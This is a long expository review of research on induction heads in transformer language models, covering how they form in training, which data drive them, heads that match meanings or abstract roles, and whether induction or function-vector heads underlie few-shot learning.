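Learning a simpler strategy first helped an induction head form in experiments by Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*. Each sequence contained eight items with their labels, drawn from 32 possible labels, and then an item to classify. The model, which had one head in each of two attention layers, first learned to guess one of the labels in the context, which raised its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Later, an induction head formed abruptly. To remove the simpler strategy, Reddy made every sequence contain each possible label exactly once, so that knowing which labels were present didn't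 help. Only two of six runs then learned to use the context correctly, while the other four got stuck at a worse solution.

Reddy explains the sudden appearance with a model of three nested quantities. The first layer's attention determines how well the second layer can match, and the second layer's attention determines how useful the final classifier can be. Guessing among the labels in the context trains the classifier to recognise them. Once it can, improvements in the two attention layers quickly reduce the loss.

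The opposite happened in Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained models on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. Every sequence had new probabilities, so the model had to estimate them from the context. With k possible tokens, the best estimate of the probability that j follows i is approximately

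(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

where c_ij is the number of times j has followed i so far, and N_i is the number of times anything has. With two possible tokens, if 2 has been followed by 1 three times and by another 2 once, the estimate for 1 is 4/6, or about 67%.

An induction head can provide these counts by spreading its attention over all the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one, which Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head. Their models first gave every token equal probability, then predicted from how common each token was in the sequence, and then switched rapidly to predicting from token pairs. The simpler frequency-based solution had delayed this switch. When the researchers changed the training data so that the overall frequencies were uninformative, the models learned to use pairs much faster, even when tested on the original kind of data.

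Their analysis of a stripped-down model suggests why. At first, the training signal for the first layer favours attending to the current token rather than the previous one. It favours the previous token only once the second layer has begun to match tokens. A first layer that attends to the current token, together with a second layer that treats all tokens alike, can count overall frequencies. This simpler solution therefore pulls the first layer towards the wrong position. The analysis also predicted that, as a by-product, the first layer would come to favour looking back an odd number of tokens, even though looking back three or five doesn't help with the task. The researchers then found this pattern in ordinary transformers.

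The two results are consistent if the simpler strategy's effect depends on which part of the model it trains. In Reddy's task, it trains the final classifier, which the induction head also needs. In the Markov task, it trains the first layer to attend to a position that the induction head does not need. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it fits Muşat and colleagues' finding that output copying develops first.

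On some tasks, a model forms more than one new circuit during training, one after another. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) created three tasks that used the same items but randomly paired them with labels in different ways. The model saw four labeled items from one task and then had to label another item. That item was not among the four, so the model could not copy its label and had to work out which task the examples came from.

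The model learned in three phases, each with its own pattern of attention. At first it attended only to the item in question and reached 30–40% accuracy, about what one would expect from choosing among three memorised answers. It then also attended to the labels in the context, but without matching them to their items, and reached about 75%. Finally, the first layer combined each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does, and accuracy reached 100%.

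Labels can help even without their items. Suppose two tasks use the same K items and K labels, but no item has the same label in both. A memorised item then has two possible labels. If one of them appears in the context, it belongs to another item in the current task, so the other must be right. With four examples in the context, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), so the expected accuracy is ½ + 2/(K − 1). In a simplified version of the experiment, the models' accuracy closely matched the researchers' theoretical prediction. This intermediate circuit is useful, but few people would guess it from a jump in accuracy.

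### What the training data must contain

An induction head is useful only if the text repeats itself in a way that helps prediction. Reddy's models could also solve the ordinary version of the task by memorising the label of each class of items. They relied more on the context when there were more classes to memorise, when items within a class varied more, or when items from the same class occurred several times in a sequence. This last property, called burstiness, is common in language, where a rare name may occur many times in one document and not at all in most others.

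Word frequencies also affect what a model learns. In natural language they roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. With frequencies like these, Reddy's model memorised the common classes and used the context for the rest. When the frequencies fell off more steeply, the rare classes were too rare to make using the context worthwhile.

Aoyama and colleagues give a formula that uses batch size and context size to predict when induction heads form in language models. The predicted and observed timing have a correlation of 0.986. According to the formula, doubling the batch size reduces the number of training steps before the heads form by about 23% but raises the number of tokens by about 55%. It also predicts that doubling the context size reduces the steps by about 35% and raises the tokens by about 30%. In models with contexts of 16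 tokens or fewer, induction heads did not form within a billion tokens of training.

This appears to contradict Muşat and colleagues' proof that longer contexts delay induction heads. But in their task, a longer context only adds more wrong answers to search through. In ordinary text, it also gives the model more tokens to learn from at each step and more repeated word pairs. Aoyama and colleagues think that in their own experiments, these benefits outweigh the harder search.

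They then changed how many passages contained a repeated pair of tokens, keeping the batch and context sizes the same. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply and end higher, but had no significant effect on when it began to rise.

In another, they trained 60 small models on artificial text based on the word pairs in real web pages. They controlled the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token (frequency), as the second A does in A B … A, and how often the token that follows is B again (reliability). Induction heads formed only when both were high enough, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. The heads formed with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, but not when those values were swapped, although 3% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. This makes sense, because a head that copies when reliability is 10% would be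 wrong nine times out of ten.

Repetition alone was not enough. In another set of artificial languages, no heads with high prefix-matching scores formed when the underlying process chose each token independently of the one before, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%. Some other measures showed partial induction-like behaviour in this case, so the result may depend on how one defines an induction head.

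### Tracing the heads to training examples

Controlled data show which properties can matter, but not which passages in a real training set have them. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, developed a way to estimate how much each training example contributes to a particular head. For an example z, the estimate is

I(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here ∇L(z) describes how the loss on that example changes with the head's weights, and ∇f describes how a measure of the head's behaviour changes with them. H describes how the slope of the training loss changes, and corrects for some weights being easier to move than others. Calculating H exactly would take far too much computation, so the method approximates it. I(z) is positive if training on z should strengthen the behaviour.

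The researchers applied this to four models from the Pythia family, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and then retrained the models to check the estimates. They ignored or repeated the most influential examples, up to 10% of the total, during the period when induction heads normally form. Ignoring these examples delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Ignoring or repeating randomly chosen examples had little effect.

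Many of the most influential examples were highly repetitive: XML, LaTeX, computer code, database entries and even meaningless strings such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. Someone cleaning a dataset might well discard such text. Examples that strongly influenced one induction head also tended to influence other induction heads, but had much less effect on other kinds of head.

The influential examples were spread evenly through training, so the jump probably didn't come from unusually useful text appearing at that moment. When the team replaced the influential examples from one part of the critical period with ones from earlier or later in training, the replacements also worked. Induction heads continued to develop even when the team excluded a random 95% of that period's examples from training. These results suggest that the data push the model fairly steadily towards induction heads and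 that the suddenness comes from how the model's parts interact, as the toy model predicts.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model extract patterns from the 2,000 most influential examples for the smallest Pythia model and write programs to generate more text with those patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores by about 10–16% by the end of the period in all four models. Later in training, models with and without extra influential examples reached similar scores, so the extra examples mainly affected how soon the heads formed.

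In-context learning also improved when the changes made induction heads form faster, and worsened when they made the heads form more slowly. The team measured it with a close variant of the token-loss difference. Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence of a link. It goes beyond the coincidence in timing that Olsson and colleagues observed, but the researchers changed the data rather than the heads themselves. Repetitive text might also teach a model other ways to use its context, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden factors remain possible.

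### What a sudden change tells a researcher

When a change is sudden, researchers know which part of training to examine. It was impractical for Chen and colleagues to calculate the influence of every training example, so they covered only the period around the heads' formation. A sudden change also makes it easier to compare the model before and after, because fewer unrelated things have time to change in between.

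But the sudden change does not show how the new circuit works, and it can hide how many parts the circuit has. Singh and colleagues also measured output copying in snapshots from normal training, giving each snapshot perfect attention. Output copying seemed to appear abruptly in these snapshots, but it developed smoothly when clamping left the model nothing else to learn. Only clamping showed that the abruptness came from output copying's interaction with the other parts.

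A sudden jump also doesn't show which circuit has formed. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues forced a head to attend only to the wrong label. The model still learned the task, by copying both labels from the context and then subtracting the wrong one. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studied simplified transformers in which several circuits can solve the same task. The random starting weights determined which circuit the model learned, and a small change in those weights could lead it to learn a different one.

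Circuits can also form suddenly without a visible jump in performance. When Minegishi and colleagues gave their model several heads in each layer, different heads developed different circuits in parallel, and accuracy rose much more smoothly. The circuits still changed abruptly, but the researchers could see this only because they already had a measure for each one. Similarly, researchers could use the prefix-matching score to tell when induction heads formed in large models because Elhage and colleagues had already worked out what these heads do from a small model.

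## Heads in large models that match meanings instead of tokens

Researchers can use the prefix-matching score to find induction heads in a model of any size, but the score does not show what else those heads do. Olsson and colleagues examined induction heads in their largest model and found some that also translate or recognise patterns. If these heads apply the induction rule to meanings instead of tokens, that simple rule could explain much more than how models handle repeated text.

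### Three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model

The paper presents three example heads. All three count as induction heads because they continue repeated random text, though the second only weakly promotes the tokens it attends to.

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Template matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal copying head repeats names and whole sentences, much like the heads in the two-layer model. When the same passage appears in English, French and German, the translation head attends from the later versions to the word in an earlier version whose meaning comes next. Its attention moves through the earlier text unevenly because the languages order their words differently and split them into different numbers of tokens. Even when it attends to the right word, it does not always raise the logit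 of the translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers complete the translation, which would fit the head's low copying score.

Olsson and colleagues tested the third head on artificial text in which each line has two words and a label. There are four types of line: a month and an animal (labelled 0), a month and a fruit (1), a colour and an animal (2), and a colour and a fruit (3). To predict a label, the head should attend to earlier lines of the same type. After "January bird", it attends mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", although "grey bird" shares a word with the current line. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to correct positions. Attention spread evenly over the earlier labels would put about 25% there.

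Olsson and colleagues describe all this with a looser version of the induction rule:

[A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B]

Some heads in large models complete the pattern [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A, and B\* resembles B, in the model's internal representations. In translation, A\* and A might be the French and English words for "dog". "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" suggests two reasons why the same head might do both literal and loose matching. Literal copying may be a special case of a more general algorithm, just as copying an English sentence is a trivial translation from English into English. Alternatively, the head may copy literally when it reads tokens directly, and match meanings when it reads what earlier layers have computed from them.

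Some arithmetic shows how the first suggestion could work. Suppose a position's attention score is 15 times the similarity between the current token and the token before that position. Identical tokens have a similarity of 1, a word and its translation 0.7, and all other pairs 0. In a text of 100 positions that contains a translation of the current token but no exact match, the position after the translation gets e^10.5/(e^10.5 + 99), or 99.7% of the attention. If the text also contains an exact match, the position after the match gets 98.9% and the position after the translation gets 1.1%. On random tokens, which rarely resemble each other, the head would look like a pure copier.

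Olsson and colleagues chose the three heads as illustrations and could not reverse-engineer them. They said only that the examples made it plausible that real heads work this way, and the examples do not establish it. Three hand-picked heads also cannot show whether heads that match meanings are usually the same ones that copy random tokens.

### Separate heads for tokens and for words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that they are mostly different heads. They distinguish token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name. Their test relies on words that consist of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing":

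1. Write a series of random tokens followed by "waxwing". Then repeat the random tokens and add "w".
2. Make a second version in which other random tokens replace everything before the repetition, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Run the model on the second version, but give one head the output it had on the first version at the position just before the final "w".
4. Measure how much the probability of "ax" rises.

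A head that copied only the next token would help with "w" but not with "ax". If the head raises the probability of "ax" before the model has reached "w", it is probably carrying information about the whole word. The concept copying score of a head is therefore the average, over 1,024 names and other entities, of

P(second token, with the head's output restored) − P(second token, without it)

The token copying score replaces the word with random tokens and measures the probability of the next token. As a control, the researchers checked whether heads promote the second of several random tokens. Some do, but in every model the largest such effect was at most a third of the largest effect for real words, so concept heads don't simply copy lists of tokens.

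Single heads have very small effects. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b raises the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points on average, and the next strongest has about a tenth of that effect. It is hard to judge from the ranking how much the heads matter without removing many of them together.

The team scored every head both as a concept head and as a token head in four models of similar size (Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b). The two scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. Few heads ranked near the top on both. Concept heads were concentrated in the early-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers.

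The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When the next word to copy is "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads attend to "ane". The concept heads' behavior fits earlier research, which found that models tend to gather information about a word at its last token. In Llama-2-7b, the concept copying score correlates at 0.44 with attention to the last token of the word. The token copying score correlates at 0.63 with attention to the next token, which is what the prefix-matching score measures.

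Token heads and concept heads overlap somewhat. The third-strongest token head in Llama-2-7b also attends a good deal to the ends of words, and each model has a few heads that seem to do both jobs. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether token or word. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, so one kind may develop from the other. The pattern in Pythia-6.9b was less clear.

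### What models lose without each kind

The researchers then removed the highest-ranking heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with averages. They gave the models a numbered list of ten words and nine entries of a second list, which contained the translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies of those words. The model had to supply the tenth entry. In Llama-2-7b the results were fairly clean:

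| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

A model can still copy English words after either kind of damage because it can copy them token by token or through their meaning. Feucht and colleagues compare this to a theory of reading in which people can either sound words out or recognise them whole. After a brain injury, one patient read CANARY as "parrot", apparently able to access the word's meaning but not its letters.

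Models without their token heads made similar mistakes. The team asked for an exact copy of a sentence that begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b dropped "not without pleasure" and changed "to" to "on". Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as different code that does the same thing.

These samples were selected. The researchers chose to remove 32 heads because that was enough to cause paraphrasing without stopping the models from copying altogether. With 32 token heads removed, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b did not paraphrase a list of words, and failed to reproduce any of them. The accuracy figures, which come from 1,024 prompts per task, are better evidence for two separate routes.

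Pythia-6.9b fits the theory less well in those figures too. Removing its token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, though the model could still copy English words. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation, but they point out that Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models, so its two kinds of head may be "somewhat fused". In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads made the model worse at copying nonsense. The separation was also weaker for single-token words, where token heads may help with translation.

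Another experiment tested what information the concept heads carry. The researchers took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7b translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while it translated another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model tended to produce the Chinese word for "child". The concept heads therefore seem to carry a meaning that the model can express in different languages, while other heads, including the function-vector heads, help determine the output language. This is much stronger evidence for matching by meaning than an attention plot, because the researchers changed the meaning of the output without changing its language.

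### Induction over abstract roles

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) describe heads that seem to match something even more abstract than a word's meaning. The researchers gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and the start of a third. In the ABA pattern the third token repeats the first, and in the ABB pattern it repeats the second. The tokens were arbitrary, and no two examples in a prompt shared any, so an ordinary induction head would have nothing to match. The model still answered correctly 95% of the time.

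To find the heads responsible, the researchers used pairs of prompts with different patterns but the same correct answer. With only one example instead of two, and everyday words in place of random tokens, a pair might be:

| Pattern | Example | Start of the next | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | fig lamp fig | oak rain | oak |
| ABB | lamp fig fig | rain oak | oak |

They ran the model on the ABA prompt but replaced one head's output at the end with its output from the ABB prompt. If the head carries the token "oak", nothing should change. If it carries the instruction to repeat the *second* item, the answer should change to "rain". For each head they calculated

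s = [ℓ\*(rain) − ℓ\*(oak)] − [ℓ(rain) − ℓ(oak)]

where ℓ is a token's logit before the replacement and ℓ\* its logit afterwards. Heads with a high score in the middle layers are the symbolic induction heads.

Yang and colleagues place them in a chain of three kinds of head. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example and mark the last one as an A or a B. Symbolic induction heads then attend to the ends of the examples and predict that the next item will be, say, another A. In later layers, retrieval heads look up which token is the A of the current example. Removing the top-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. To get the same effect by removing low-scoring heads from the same layers, the researchers had to remove almost all of the model's heads.

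Across all heads, this score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic and ordinary induction heads are separate sets. That conclusion is a little strong, because most heads score near zero on both measures, and a low correlation over thousands of heads does not rule out a few that do both. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the ordinary induction heads also do most of the abstract processing. The symbolic score had a correlation of 0.82 with a measure of function-vector heads, so symbolic heads and function-vector heads may be largely the same.

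The word "symbolic" also needs qualification. When Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs on different prompts, the outputs mostly reflected the item's role but retained traces of the particular token. They therefore think the model only approximates the three-step procedure.

### What "similar" has to mean

In all these cases, the head still follows the induction rule by finding an earlier place that resembles the current one and using what followed it. The exact version, [A][B] … [A] → [B], needs no further definition because anyone can check whether two tokens are identical. The looser version can't be used to predict anything until someone defines "similar". If researchers decide after the fact that whatever the head attended to was similar, no observation could count against the rule.

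Some experiments avoid this by defining "similar" in advance, as with Olsson and colleagues' templates, bilingual word lists, and the ABA and ABB patterns. However, each definition covers only one task. "January bird" shares a template with "April fish" but a word with "grey bird", and if we know only that a head matches loosely, we can't predict which similarity it will use in ordinary prose.

A fuller answer would describe the representations that the heads use. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, took a step in this direction by adding together the W_OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b:

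L = Σ W_OV, over the 80 heads

Multiplying a word's vector by L keeps mainly the information that these heads copy. The researchers tested this with analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, which should land nearest to Beijing. Accuracy reached 80% with L, compared with 47% for the unprocessed vectors. The same calculation with token heads worked better for spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. The results held when the researchers kept only the 256 strongest of L's 4,096 directions.

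So the model represents meaning and spelling in partly separate directions, and the heads' weights help locate them. This narrows down where to look for a definition of "similar" but doesn't provide one, because 256 directions can encode many kinds of resemblance. Many other relations worked poorly even after the multiplication. Because W_OV governs only copying, the method describes how B\* resembles B better than it describes how A\* resembles A.

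The best test of induction, a sequence of repeated random tokens, is also less informative when heads match loosely. It isolates literal matching, so it cannot show whether a head also matches synonyms or templates, and a head that works mainly with meanings may score poorly on it. This test covered the heads' main behaviour in the two-layer model, but a large model needs a separate test for each kind of similarity.

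Matching by meaning may also be less reliable than matching by token in long texts. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, hid facts in long texts and asked for them either by a word that appeared in the passage or by a description that shared no word with it. Descriptions worked 95% of the time at short range but only 0–16% of the time at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, even in a model with 70 billion parameters, while shared words continued to work. The softmax might partly explain this. In the arithmetic example above, the position after a translation would get only 22% of the attention in a text of 128,000 positions, while the position after an exact match would still get 96%. Oskin tested whole models, not individual heads, so the experiment does not show that concept induction heads fail at a distance.

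### Is it still the same mechanism?

One can reply that none of this is a problem for the explanation, because induction heads run one algorithm and larger models just give it richer things to compare. In the same way, a programmer can understand a sorting program without knowing whether it will sort numbers or surnames, because the comparison is supplied separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* already described induction heads as a kind of nearest-neighbour search that looks for the most similar earlier case. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents them as an example of computation that follows the same procedure whatever the content.

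The mathematics supports this reply. In a deeper model, the full residual stream replaces the token embeddings in the K-composition term from the two-layer derivation:

score_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK P x_{j−1}

Here x_i and x_{j−1} are the vectors that the two heads read, and P is still the W_OV matrix of the previous-token head. If earlier layers have written similar meanings into similar directions, the two heads will match meanings with no change to their wiring. *How Transformers Get Rich* proves that two layers with MLPs can efficiently carry out induction with a general similarity measure, provided it is mathematically well behaved. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that even the basic two-layer circuit can give some weight to earlier passages that only partly match the current one, though this partial matching depends on how many tokens match rather than on their meanings. Both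 proofs establish what transformers can do, and the first leaves the choice of similarity measure open.

The best evidence from trained models comes from *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), which studied two models that predict missing amino acids in proteins. Proteins often contain the same segment twice, sometimes with mutations in one copy. The models filled in a missing amino acid correctly about 99% of the time when the copies were identical and 79% when they differed.

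The researchers then located the components that each task needs. In the larger model, ESM-3, the circuit for identical copies used about 14% of the components, and the circuit for mutated copies about 17%. The larger circuit also handled identical copies, but the smaller one did not fully handle mutated copies, as one would expect if loose matching uses the components for literal matching plus some additional ones.

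Much of the addition seems to measure similarity. Some neurons in the early layers respond to groups of amino acids that often replace each other in evolution, such as isoleucine and valine. Many of these groups match BLOSUM62, a table that biologists published in 1992 to score such replacements. In later layers, induction heads attend to the corresponding position in the other copy and promote the amino acid they find there. This search-and-copy step is a small part of the mechanism, and most of the explanation has to cover what the step compares. Of the 149 heads that the team consistently found to be important in ESM-3, only seven were induction heads. There were 3,394 important neurons, though not all of them encode similarity.

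The protein case is unusually favourable because biologists had a table of amino acid similarities decades before anyone trained these models, and no comparable table exists for the meanings of words. The test also let the copies differ only in the surroundings of the missing amino acid. The missing amino acid itself was always the same in both, so the final step was still literal copying.

There are two further difficulties with the claim that the mechanism is the same in language models. The first is how concept induction heads are wired. When such a head attends to "ane", the last token of "windowpane", the key at that position has to reflect what came before the whole word. A previous-token head would supply only "p", the token just before "ane". Some other component must carry the information across the word, so the simplest two-head account does not cover these heads, even if they follow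 the looser rule.

The other difficulty is that a model can do an induction-like task without induction heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers on the ABA and ABB patterns, with one example in each prompt. The models developed symbol abstraction heads, as Llama3-70B had, but not symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. They stored the two new tokens in separate directions of the residual stream, then rotated those directions according to the pattern so that the right token ended up where the model reads its answer. Even a network without attention learned the task. When the researchers switched its internal representation of the pattern from ABA to ABB or the reverse, its answers changed accordingly in every run. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads may form only if the rules are more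 varied and it is less certain which one applies.

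## Whether induction heads drive few-shot learning

The most ambitious claim about induction heads is that they explain few-shot learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, and described repeating an arbitrary sequence as a simple form of few-shot learning. But they measured a jump in the token-loss difference, not in few-shot accuracy. Many later researchers treated the two as the same, and induction heads became the standard explanation of both.

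Literal copying can't explain few-shot learning when the answer is not in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", but a literal induction head at the last colon attends to the tokens that followed the earlier colons, so it promotes "Athens" and "Beijing". Some other mechanism must identify the task as naming capitals.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for that something else. They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, many prompts with examples of opposites and averaged its residual stream at the last token in layer 12. They then added this average to prompts that contained a new word but no examples. The model gave the word's opposite 24% of the time, so the average must have carried some information about the task. To find out which attention heads supply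 this information, they scored every head as follows:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for one task and average the head's output at the last token. The words differ from prompt to prompt, so the average mainly keeps what the prompts have in common.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that "hot: cold, tall: short, big:" becomes "hot: short, tall: cold, big:". The examples no longer demonstrate a consistent task.
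3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from step 1.
4. Measure how much the probability of the right answer, here "small", goes up.

The score for one prompt is

s = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, output replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

If the replacement raises the probability of "small" from 0.20 to 0.23, the head scores 0.03 on that prompt. Its overall score is the average over many prompts and tasks, and the highest-scoring heads are the function-vector heads.

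GPT-J has 448 heads. Todd and colleagues took the ten with the highest scores and added up their average outputs for a task, which gave a single vector, the function vector. Adding it to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model largely made up for missing or misleading examples:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39% | 91% |
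| GPT-J, no examples | 6% | 58% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), shuffled examples | 52% | 97% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), no examples | 8% | 84% |

These figures are averages over six tasks and include only questions the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning "The word 'x', means", the antonym vector raised the share of answers containing the opposite of x from 1.5% to 55%.

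The same antonym vector works for any word, so a function vector does not contain the answer. It also has much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that it triggers a computation in later layers. An induction head, by contrast, directly promotes a particular token.

Function-vector heads and induction heads are easy to confuse from their attention alone. At the end of a few-shot prompt, function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. A literal induction head at the last colon would do the same, because each answer followed a colon. Todd and colleagues found that some of the function-vector heads they identified did not show the induction pattern on other repeated text, so an attention plot for a few-shot prompt is not enough to tell the two kinds apart.

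### Separate heads with related scores

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 45 tasks, including translation, changing verbs to the past tense and naming the sport a person plays. They scored the heads on 26 of these tasks and tested the heads' importance on the other 19. The function-vector score already measures an effect on few-shot answers, so using the same tasks for both steps would have been circular.

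The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. In the largest models, which have 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so an overlap of 5–15% would be one to three heads. In the smallest model, which has 48 heads, the top 2% is a single head.

Yet the induction and function-vector scores are correlated. In most of the models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. A researcher who ablates the top 10% of heads by induction score will therefore probably remove many function-vector heads too, and may wrongly attribute the resulting damage to the loss of induction.

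To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt used ablation with exclusion:

1. Give every head an induction score and a function-vector score.
2. Set aside the top 2% of function-vector heads, which will stay intact.
3. Rank the remaining heads by induction score and replace the outputs of the highest with averages, starting with 1% of the model's heads and going up to 20%.
4. Measure few-shot accuracy on the 19 evaluation tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, and compare it with the accuracy after removing the same number of random heads.
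5. Repeat the procedure the other way round, keeping the top 2% of induction heads and removing function-vector heads.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but less than removing function-vector heads. With exclusion, most of the harm from removing induction heads disappeared. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing them reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did serious damage. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

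The ranking was reversed for the token-loss difference in all but the smaller models. Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusions differ from those of Olsson and colleagues mainly because of the choice of measure.

The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because their score measures how much a head affects few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only where a head attends on random text. Heads selected for their effect on one set of tasks are likely to matter on other similar tasks. The ablations show that a high induction score is a poor guide to which heads a large model needs for few-shot learning. They are weaker evidence that matching and copying play no part in it, because a function-vector head spared from ablation might also work by matching and copying.

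Function-vector heads may not all do the same thing either. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides them into writers and cancellers, based on tests with two families of rules in three Pythia models. If some of these heads counteract others, removing them all at once shows only their net effect.

Kapl and colleagues found the same few-shot ranking in all three of their models. But when they removed larger numbers of induction heads, the two variants that duplicate or reuse layers lost more few-shot performance than the standard model. How much a model relies on induction heads for few-shot learning therefore seems to depend partly on how its layers were built up, not only on its size.

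### Heads that change during training

Induction heads might still matter for few-shot learning by helping function-vector heads develop. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight training snapshots of each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared and then improved gradually, so function-vector heads probably don't explain the first gains.

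Many of the heads that became strong function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which then fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers never saw a function-vector head become an induction head.

They offer two explanations and call both conjectures. In the first, induction is a stepping stone. It is easier to learn, and some heads later replace it with a more effective mechanism. This fits the order of events, but it does not explain why some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.

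The second conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with something else. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention had become more varied, though they could still do induction. Removing only the function-vector heads that show little sign of induction seriously damaged few-shot learning. This makes the conjecture harder to defend, because those heads should matter less if the combination were essential.

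Snapshots cannot show whether function-vector heads *need* induction heads to develop first. Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training.

### The case for induction heads

A year earlier, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They studied Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which have about 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama-3-8B) or 3% with averages.

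Some of their tasks used patterns that a model is unlikely to have learned in training. In one, it had to label letter sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random sequences as "Bar". In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". With ten examples in the prompt, Llama-3-8B had the following accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%:

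| Heads removed | Repeated letters | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 99% |
| Top 1% by prefix matching | 60% | 96% |
| Random 1% | 86% | 99% |
| Top 3% by prefix matching | 52% | 69% |
| Random 3% | 80% | 98% |

Removing induction heads also hurt few-shot learning on ordinary language tasks, though less consistently. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none, and how much of that benefit remained after they removed attention heads. On a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective, Llama-3-8B lost 64% of the benefit when they removed the top 1% of induction heads, compared with 12% when they removed random heads. On hate speech detection, removing induction heads was no worse than removing random ones.

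These experiments measured few-shot accuracy directly, so the choice of measure cannot explain the disagreement with Yin and Steinhardt. They suggest that some of the heads Crosbie and Shutova removed also behaved like function-vector heads. This is plausible, since Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads did more harm than removing random ones until they protected the function-vector heads. However, they did not repeat Crosbie and Shutova's tasks with those heads protected, so they have not shown that this explains Crosbie and Shutova's results.

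Crosbie and Shutova also tested how the heads work by leaving them in place but stopping each token from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same category. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads reduced accuracy on the repeated-letter task to 65%, nearly as low as when the heads were removed. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern often did more damage than removing the heads. This may be because a head whose usual targets are blocked must attend to other tokens and can pass on misleading information, while a head replaced by its average output cannot.

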